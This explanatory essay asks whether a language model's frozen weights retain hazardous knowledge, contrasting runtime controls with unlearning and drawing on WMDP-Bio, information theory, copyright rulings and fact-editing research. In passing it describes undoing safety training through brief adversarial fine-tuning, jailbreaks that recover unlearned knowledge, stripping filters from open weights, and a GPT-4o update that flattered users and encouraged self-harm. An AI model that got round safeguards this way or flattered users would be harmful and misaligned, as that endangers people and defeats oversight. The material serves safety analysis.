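# Whether a language model's frozen weights hold harmful knowledge, and what control at runtime can change

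## How models are trained, frozen and controlled, and the argument built on this

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers, that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. Trained models can answer some questions whose answers would help a person cause serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

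Some safeguards change the model's weights through further training. Others operate while people use the model, such as an instruction placed before the user's question, a filter that blocks certain answers, or a rule about who gets access. Because these runtime controls leave the weights unchanged, many people conclude that they can hide dangerous knowledge but never remove it.

### Weights, activations and context

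Engineers call a model's adjustable numbers weights, or parameters. Each one sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another, and together they determine what output the network produces for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of advanced models, states the common view that weights "capture what the model has learned".

The research models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* each have 6.9 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each model fits in a file of about 14 gigabytes. The network has 32 layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers.

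Suppose someone asks such a model for the capital of Australia. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that is part of the weights. The first layer combines these lists with its own weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new lists to the second layer. Each later layer does the same with different weights. The temporary numbers produced during this process are called activations. A seven-token question produces roughly 900,000 of them, even counting only those that each layer passes to the next. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the beginning of "Canberra" should get a high one. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next token.

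In compact form:

p(next token | context) = f(context; W)

Here W stands for all the weights. The context is all the text the model gets for one run: the developer's system instructions, the user's messages, and any documents fetched by a search or results from tools. The activations are the intermediate results of computing f. If the next question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, the context, the activations and the answer change, but W stays the same, as does every byte of the 14-gigabyte file.

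An ordinary commercial chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, though users often think they do because the chatbot appears to remember what they told it a minute ago. The software feeds the earlier conversation back in as context each time the chatbot replies. (Researchers have also built models that do update some weights in use.) An instruction not to discuss pathogens works the same way, as added text in the context that shifts the activations and therefore the probabilities.

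### Which stages of development change the weights

The weights get most of their content in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model. At each position the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and computes a loss L, the negative logarithm of that probability. It then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

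W_new = W_old − η · ∇L(W_old)

where η is a small step size and ∇L, the gradient, records how the loss responds to each weight. O'Brien and colleagues made about 131,000 such updates, with a refined version of the rule, over 550 billion tokens. Nobody types in a fact at any point. Facts get in because weights that reflect them predict the text better.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes an unreliable assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller datasets, either showing it good answers or rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that developers may update all the parameters or use methods that need less computation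 because they train only a small number. Both approaches change the weights, but they mostly build on knowledge the model already has. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and add that it is hard to remove afterwards.

The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; the last column marks where W moves.

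| Stage | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers, cleans and filters the training text | Not yet, but this settles what they can absorb |
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict the text | Yes, at every step |
| Post-training, including safety training | Fine-tunes the model to be useful and to decline some requests | Yes |
| System integration | Adds instructions, filters, search and other tools | No |
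| Deployment | Lets people use the result | No |
| Later updates | Fine-tunes again, or revises the filters and databases | Only with new fine-tuning |

Developers turn a model into a system by integrating it with other components. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. "Frozen" here means only that the weights of each version stay fixed while it serves users. Developers often continue fine-tuning after launch and release the result as an update, so people who use a product in March and again in June may get answers from different weights under the same name.

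### Open weights and served models

Which controls can operate depends on who holds the weights. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps W on its own servers, so every request passes through its machines, whether users send text through an app or through an API, an interface for other programs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, says a host can therefore monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these controls over the downloaded copy. The developer can ship a filter with the weights. Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

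Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 that illustrate the difference. In April, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, the company released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed this release in the same way.

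Some arrangements fall between open and closed weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, which changes the weights without giving customers a copy. Closed weights could also be stolen, which would make them something like open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

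A provider can also serve one model under several sets of controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity on Fable, the version for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, and that Fable 5 automatically routed certain biology, chemistry and cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A weak answer to one of those requests therefore came from Opus 4.8 and was not evidence of what the stronger model's weights could produce.

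### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A model's weights hold what it knows of harmful subjects.
2. The weights do not change while the model is in use.
3. Runtime controls, such as instructions, filters and access rules, leave the weights untouched.

*First conclusion:* runtime control can suppress this knowledge but cannot remove it.

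*Second conclusion:* anyone who can avoid the control has the capability, so only a change of weights takes it away.

Suppression makes a model less likely to output knowledge that someone could still recover from its weights. Removal changes the weights so that nobody can recover the knowledge from them.

Premises 2 and 3 are close to true by definition, at least for ordinary models, since a runtime control governs a deployed model without altering W. If premise 1 also holds, the first conclusion follows easily. If some context c would lead the model to a harmful answer, a filter that stops c from reaching the model doesn't change f(c; W), so c would have the same effect as before once the filter was switched off. Most of the difficulty is therefore in premise 1 and the meaning of "hold" and "knows". The file contains numbers rather than pages of text, but given a suitable context, those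 numbers yield sentences about anthrax. People disagree about whether that counts as holding or knowing the information.

The second conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires, among other things, that someone can get around the control. The owner of a downloaded copy can easily do this by leaving out the filter. A user of a served model is much less likely to succeed, because they have to find wording that gets past the filter without the provider noticing and closing the account. So an argument that is nearly conclusive for open weights can be rather weak for a well-guarded service.

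The conclusion also treats knowledge and capability as one thing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this conclusion in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They argue that a model without hazardous knowledge is safer even when a user has broken through its refusals, and so they favor unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. But they also concede that a model may have the facts and lack the reasoning ability to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Conversely, a model with a search tool can find facts in its context that its weights never contained, so changing the weights may not remove the capability.

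Finally, "only a change of weights" is easy to misread as "any change of weights". Safety training, for example, changes the weights, so a refusal learned this way comes from W and is still there when somebody downloads the file. It should not be counted as a runtime control. System instructions and filters can also cause refusals, but they act at runtime and stay on the provider's servers. A user who sees only the refusal usually cannot tell which kind it is.

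Being in the weights does not make trained refusal a form of removal, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* relays the finding that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods of this general type had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone deliberately trains the harmful behaviour back in. A few dozen steps is very little next to the 131,000 updates that built their own models, and it is hard to see how so short a course could teach a subject from nothing. More plausibly it uncovers what was there. (The comparison is rough, because a single step can cover much more or much less text.)

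The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. It cites evidence that the gap widens as models grow. It advises developers who plan to publish weights to estimate the gap before training begins, because they cannot revise their training choices once the weights are out. Safety training does change the weights, but harmful knowledge often survives the change.

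### WMDP-Bio, the usual test

Checking these claims requires a measure of harmful knowledge, but a public test on building biological weapons would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues designed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, to avoid this problem. Specialists wrote four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Most of the experiments on removing or preventing harmful knowledge use the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions.

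Its questions fall into six topics: dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), research on enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, and ways access to dangerous biology could widen. One question, which illustrates how the proxy works, asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapy researcher would need to know. Li and colleagues collected precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous facts rather than the facts themselves, on the theory that a model that lacks the surrounding knowledge probably also lacks the most dangerous knowledge.

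Li and colleagues tried to check this assumption. While writing the test, they had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and they used these as a private comparison set. They report that models with lower scores on the public questions are also less capable for malicious use. The check is useful, but because it also consists of multiple-choice questions, it cannot show whether a model could guide a person through laboratory work, where the ability to interpret images or handle tools may matter as much as factual recall. They therefore take a low score to suggest that a model lacks knowledge needed for misuse, but do not take a high score as proof that it is dangerous. Even a low score can mislead, since a model may have knowledge that its answers do not show.

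The multiple-choice format creates a different problem. Guessing at random among four options gives a score of 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%, which requires no knowledge of biology. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. A score of 50% on the full test might therefore reflect little more than skill at multiple-choice tests.

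O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version. Their ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text, shows how much difference this makes:

| Questions | Accuracy of the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% |
| The 405 that models can guess without the question | 73.33% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.20% |

The model knows some of this biology, because it scored above the range of about 22% to 28% that random guessing on 868 questions would produce 95% of the time. But it knows much less than the headline figure implies.

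They also built a version that hides the options altogether. In this cloze format, the software gives the model the question, takes each of the four candidate answers in turn, and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation:

score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁; W)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Dividing by n keeps short answers from scoring higher merely because they are short, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model is given each option separately, so it cannot compare the four for tell-tale differences. Some questions do not suit this format ("Both A and C" makes no sense on its own), so 197 are excluded, leaving 1,076. Results on WMDP-Bio can differ considerably between the full, robust and cloze versions, so a score means little unless the version is known.

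## What it means to say that weights encode knowledge

The argument's first premise is that a model's weights hold its knowledge of harmful subjects. Researchers often say that weights "encode" knowledge, which can mean at least four things: that the weights carry information about a fact, that someone with certain tools could extract the fact, that the model would output the fact if prompted suitably, or that the model knows the fact as a person might. The same weights can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so two people who disagree about whether a model "still has" a piece of knowledge may be answering different questions.

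### Information: would the weights have differed?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines exactly what it would take to remove a fact from a model's weights. Its example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 and the training text had reflected this. If training followed by unlearning would still have produced weights with no predictable difference, the weights hold no information about which year is correct. Only differences that depend on the founding year count, because training is partly random and two runs can produce different weights anyway.

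Deeb and Roger write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after an unlearning process U. The process fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For any weights W,

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights and H(Y | W) is what remains afterwards. Someone who considers the two years equally likely starts with exactly one bit of uncertainty. Now imagine a hundred training runs, half of them in a world where the answer is 1948 and half in a world where it is 1949. A reader examines each of the resulting files and names the right year 90 times, with the mistakes spread evenly over the two years. The remaining uncertainty is

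−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the weights carry about 0.53 bits of the one bit. Strictly, this is a minimum, because a better reader might get more out of the same files. The scale is far from linear: a reader who is right 60% of the time has found only 0.03 bits, and one who is right 99% of the time has found 0.92.

The hundred runs are imaginary. A developer has one set of weights from one world, and nobody can compute mutual information from that. Deeb and Roger use many facts in place of many worlds. They retrain an unlearned model on some of the facts and test it on others. If the model does well on the others, the information must have been in the weights. If it scores close to chance, they conclude only that the weights probably hold little of the information, since some other attack might have worked.

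The definition also covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess. A model that knows what the WHO is can rule out that it is a million years old without ever having seen its founding date. A good score on guessable questions therefore does not show that the weights contain the particular facts.

### What a particular reader can extract

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. Real readers are more limited, and one can build the limit into the measure. Let R be the set of procedures that a reader can carry out, each of which takes the weights and returns a probability for every possible answer. The usable information is then

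I_R(W → Y) = H(Y) − min over r in R of E[−log₂ r(Y | W)]

The last term is the average surprisal of the true answer under the best procedure in R. R must include simple guessing. If R contains every possible procedure, the result equals ordinary mutual information. For any smaller R, the result is the same or lower.

The choice of R can change whether the same model counts as holding a piece of knowledge. Researchers sometimes test for knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact off the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail to reach high accuracy on models treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP. Yet jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, still extract the knowledge from such models, so someone who relied on the probe would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

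The two measures also respond differently to further work on the weights. Computation on a file cannot add mutual information about a fact that was not in it. It can increase usable information, however, because one person's work can make a file readable to others who could not read it before. For example, fine-tuning a model on one set of facts may make it output a second, unrelated set that it had stopped producing. The fine-tuning data contained no information about the second set, so that information must already have been in the weights.

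### What the model would answer

One can say that a model knows a fact if it would answer correctly under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone ever asks. Similarly, a glass in padding is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it without the padding. Most everyday talk about what models know uses "know" in this sense, and most tests measure knowledge in this sense too. In one common kind of test, researchers take a fact from a database, turn it into a sentence with a blank, and credit the model with the fact if it fills the blank correctly.

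Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call something close to this "instrumental knowledge", knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose a ball on a box every time. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, describe the same problem with plain facts. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but produce "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded.

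Whether such a model knows the fact depends on which conditions count as suitable. A teacher might require the right answer under nearly every wording. A safety tester has reason to count one successful wording as enough, because a determined person can try hundreds. But that person also has to recognise the right answer. If the model says Berlin once and Hamburg the rest of the time, a user who doesn't already know the capital of Germany has learned little.

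### What philosophers would call knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally required more than a correct answer for knowledge, since a lucky guess is also correct. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and worked out what each would require of a language model. They then tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals.

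| Definition | What the model must satisfy | Result for the platypus |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The proposition is true; the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Fails |
| Justified true belief | The proposition is true, the model is confident of it, and there is an acceptable justification | Passes |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Trivial, if stating it is enough |
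| Intellectual virtue | The proposition is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth | No agreed test |
| Predictive success | The model probably has true beliefs about the proposition and its relevant consequences | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It passes the last one because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time. Plenty of people would give the same four answers, and few of us would conclude that they don't know a platypus is a mammal, so the first definition seems too strict for ordinary purposes. The second may be too easy to meet, because Fierro and colleagues obtained the justification by prompting the model to explain its answer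 step by step, and a sound explanation produced on request need not be what led to the original answer.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in principle. 52% of the computer scientists agreed with defining knowledge as true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed, so some of the dispute about models is about what "knowledge" means.

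Yildirim and Paul add a different requirement, a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of real objects and forces. People rely partly on such a model to know that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball. Yildirim and Paul call this "worldly" knowledge, and their best evidence that a system trained on text can acquire some of it comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves from sequences of earlier moves. They could read the state of the whole board from the model's activations, and altering this internal board changed the model's predictions accordingly. But training required more than a million examples of a game with 64 squares. The evidence from ordinary language models was weaker. In one study of colour words, the models' internal similarities had a correlation of about 0.2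 with human colour perception. Yildirim and Paul judged in 2023 that in most realistic settings models would have mainly instrumental knowledge, with limited or partial worldly knowledge, though they expected larger models to do better.

### Four hard cases

The four readings agree on ordinary examples, such as a chatbot that reliably names the capital of France. They come apart in stranger ones.

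| Case | Information | Usable information | Disposition to answer | Philosophers' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, key lost | Usually yes | No | No | No |
| Model that always answers wrongly | Yes | Yes, once the reader notices | Depends on the conditions | Disputed |
| Model that can derive an untaught fact | Only if the fact could have been otherwise | Yes, if the reader can run the derivation | Yes | Depends on the definition |
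| Interpreter that supplies the answer | No | No, after subtracting what the reader brings | Yes, unless the prompts are limited | No |

Suppose a developer encrypts a 14-gigabyte model with a standard 256-bit key and then destroys every copy of the key. Somebody with unlimited time could try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys until one produced a working model, so the mutual information has hardly changed. That search is impossible on any real computer, so the usable information is zero as long as the cipher holds. If the developer instead uses a one-time pad, which combines the file with a random key of the same length, every possible original is equally consistent with the result and the mutual information is exactly zero. An attacker would notice no difference between the two encrypted files, which is a good reason not to treat mutual information as the measure of danger, even though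 a value of zero is the strongest guarantee available.

With two options, a model that always names the wrong year for the WHO carries the full bit, nearly twice as much as one that is right 90% of the time, because the user can reverse its answer. With four options, one wrong answer picked at random excludes a single option and yields about 0.42 bits, but repeating the question would soon leave only the right one. Unlearning can create such models. In one method that Deeb and Roger tested, the developer trains the model on every incorrect option of each multiple-choice question. The correct answer is the only option left out, so the training data depends on the fact that the developer wants to remove. A method that lowers the probability of the true answer has a similar weakness if it goes too far, since an unusually low probability identifies the answer as clearly as a high one.

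Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to the alternatives. If we measure confidence by its answers, the model that always gives the wrong year believes that year, and so does not know the right one. We say that a human liar knows the truth because we have grounds other than the liar's answers for attributing the belief. Someone who found the right year in the model's activations might say that the model knows it too, but would have to explain why that internal state counts as a belief.

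The third case matters more for dangerous subjects. A capable model can work out that 4,817 × 369 is 1,777,473 even if that product appears nowhere in its training text. Yet the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero by definition, because the answer could not have been different and so there is no uncertainty to reduce. This is not true of facts about the world. If a person's age at death follows from two dates in the weights, the weights also carry information about the age, and removing it completely means removing or disturbing at least one of the dates. Deeb and Roger therefore kept derivable facts out of their tests. They also filtered WMDP before using it, because some of its questions test skills and others draw on the same pieces of information. These exclusions make their method more reliable but less informative about knowledge that a model could reassemble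 from what an ordinary biology education covers.

Fierro and colleagues' strict version of true belief also has a problem here, because it requires a model to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. A model that believed all the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, and no mathematician meets that standard.

A lawsuit over song lyrics provides an example of the fourth case. OpenAI wanted to show that users can provoke a chatbot into reproducing a text, so it used a prompt that set thirteen small puzzles and asked for their one-word answers in a row. One puzzle asked for another way of saying "without breath", another for six times six in digits, and another for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper when Germany won the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which is also a German word for "new"). The answers formed lines from two German pop songs. A model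 that had not been trained on either song could have produced these lines, because the puzzles already encoded the lyrics.

Taken to its limit, this would make "encode" meaningless. For any file and any text of the same length, some key converts one into the other, so every 14-gigabyte file would "contain" every 14-gigabyte text, even though all the content is in the key. To avoid this, we can count only the information that the weights add to what the reader already has. This is I(W; Y | S), where S stands for the prompt, the key and everything else the reader brings. Deeb and Roger take the same precaution in their experiment by requiring that the facts they retrain on should not help a model that never learned the facts they test. The 405 WMDP-Bio questions that models can answer from the options alone have the same defect as the puzzles, since the test itself gives the answer away.

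### Two courts on what weights contain

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The thirteen puzzles come from the Munich case, in which GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the regional court found that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. With online search switched off, GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the text of a given song was, and had received recognisable though altered versions. The judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for this to be chance. They thought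 OpenAI's puzzles were nothing like GEMA's plain requests.

OpenAI argued that its parameters do not store texts but reflect relationships and patterns learned from the training data as a whole. LG München I replied that it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the recording, and a text scattered across the parameters can be a copy too. The court did not require anyone to show where in the model a song is located. It added that there would be a copy even if only someone with full access to the parameters could make the text perceptible. In the terms used above, the court required the information to be usable, but accepted that it might take a very well-equipped reader to use it.

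In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court considered whether Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy. She wrote, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

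The Munich and London findings conflict less than they appear to. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties in London agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images, so the judge did not have to decide the question. Getty had not argued otherwise, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, and relied instead on section 27(3) of the copyright act, under which an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The Munich case involved a different kind of model, and the court there had evidence that particular models had output particular texts.

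The two courts do disagree, though, about whether learned patterns can contain a copy. In Munich, OpenAI described its models much as the London judge described Stable Diffusion. She treated the fact that the model had learned "patterns and features" as part of the reason there was no copy. The Munich judges held that weights could consist of learned patterns and still contain a copy, if the text could be extracted. The Munich view seems right as a claim about information, because a pattern specific enough to regenerate a whole song contains that song.

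*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post about the rulings, objects that the ability to reproduce a text does not automatically show that the model stores it. The post cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure held, a model with 6.9 billion weights could store roughly 3.1 gigabytes, or less than a twentieth of a bit for each of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in training. Such a model could not retain its whole training text. It would have ample room for nine songs, however, so the average is little help in judging whether it kept a particular text, perhaps one repeated on hundreds of websites.

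Neither ruling is necessarily final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the Munich case as pending at the higher regional court in September 2026, and the firm's *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed an appeal in the London case as pending in May 2026.

Copyright is also an imperfect guide to whether a model holds dangerous knowledge, because it protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. LG München I distinguished between extracting information from a work, which it did not regard as infringement, and taking the whole work into the parameters. A model could contain no copy of any microbiology paper and still explain what the papers found, because it had learned "patterns and features" from them, and these are what a person seeking to misuse the model would want.

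### The reading that matters for misuse

For misuse, knowledge is best understood as usable information, meaning something useful that the likely attacker can get from the model with the tools and skills they have, and could not get elsewhere. A model can help a poisoner without having justified beliefs about toxins, just as a printed manual can. Information in the weights that would take 10⁷⁷ attempts to decode doesn't count, because the poisoner couldn't use it.

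On this reading, premise 1 can be true of a file for one reader and false for another. The same weights may hold usable instructions for someone who can download them, fine-tune them and inspect the activations, but almost nothing for a customer who can only type questions into a well-guarded service. Suppression reduces what weaker readers can extract, while removal has to defeat the strongest reader a developer can realistically expect, so a claim of removal means little unless it specifies who that reader is.

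The other readings still bear somewhat on the danger. A tendency to answer correctly under ordinary questioning is the easiest to measure, and it gives a lower bound on what an attacker can get. Some of the philosophers' conditions affect how useful the answers are. A novice who cannot check the output needs it to be consistent and right about related matters, which is roughly what the predictive definition requires. A model that contradicts itself from one step to the next would be a poor laboratory guide. Worldly knowledge might matter when something goes wrong in a way that no text in the training data describes.

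Mutual information is too strict a test of whether a model is dangerous today, but it is relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights. The set R grows as attackers get faster computers and researchers publish better extraction methods, while the downloaded file stays the same. A later reader may therefore recover a fact that current fine-tuning cannot, unless the mutual information is zero, in which case no method can recover the fact from the weights.

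## How facts are stored in the weights

Whether a developer can remove a fact from a model depends partly on how the weights store it. Researchers have studied this mostly with harmless facts, such as who owns a company or which city a landmark is in, and mostly in small models with public weights. They now have a fairly good account of how a model recalls a fact, but they disagree about whether the fact is stored in a particular place in the weights.

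### How a model recalls a fact

Almost all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the list of numbers at a position. Both add to it:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). For each model, they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see what changed. They found that the models complete such sentences in three steps.

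1. *The model builds up the subject.* At the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward parts of the early layers add numbers that represent things associated with it. One can get a rough view of the result by converting the list at that position into words, as if it were the model's final output. In GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" yielded "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", among others.
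2. *The relation reaches the last position.* Information about "is owned by" moves to the end of the sentence, where the model will produce its next token.
3. *Attention fetches the answer.* In the upper layers, attention carries the fitting association from the subject to the last position.

When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward parts, the share of subject-related words in GPT-2's list fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%. The third step involves selection, because the right answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's list before attention brought it to the top. In 68% of the sentences, the final answer was already the top word in the output of at least one attention part.

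For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention part, whose weights linked the subject to the answer. So attention heads store associations as well as the feed-forward parts. However, converting lists into words is approximate, and the other 32% of sentences must reach their answers in some other way.

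### From key-value memories to editing

The idea that feed-forward parts work as a memory is slightly older. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a part has the form of a lookup:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming list, K and V are two blocks of weights, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a "key" that measures how well x matches some pattern, and the corresponding row of V is a "value" that the layer adds in proportion to the match. These blocks make up about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In a 16-layer model, graduate students looked at the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 keys and found a recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text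 about television shows.

However, a layer combines many values rather than using one key to look up a single value. A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value, so the prediction came from the combination of values.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where particular facts are recalled. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the subject, so that the model no longer recognises "The Space Needle" and usually gets the city wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal list to its value from the normal run:

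effect = p(Seattle | noisy subject, one list restored) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured an average drop of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, so Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward modules in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

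Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) tests the idea by changing the weights. It treats one block of feed-forward weights as an associative memory, in which multiplying the weights by a key returns a value. For example, suppose a memory has only two weights, (4, 2), and the key for fact A is (1, 1) and the key for fact B is (1, −1). The memory returns 4 + 2 = 6 for A and 4 − 2 = 2 for B. Neither weight alone contains either fact, so setting the first weight to zero ruins both answers, changing them to 2 and −2. Erasing only A requires changing both weights, to (1, −1), which returns 0 for A and still returns 2 for B.

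ROME does the same on a larger scale:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The key k represents the subject, Λ is the correction that produces the new answer, and C records how other keys overlap so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. In a model with lists of 4,096 numbers and the usual fourfold wider inner layer, W contains about 67 million numbers, and an edit to one fact changes practically all of them. In a test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing. (The edit leaves its own mark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the regular form of the change can reveal which layer somebody edited and what kind of relation they changed.)

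### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between where causal tracing locates a fact in GPT-J and where editing that fact works best, although the two should match if tracing shows where a fact is stored. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly, edited each one at various layers, and compared the edit's success with the strength of the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

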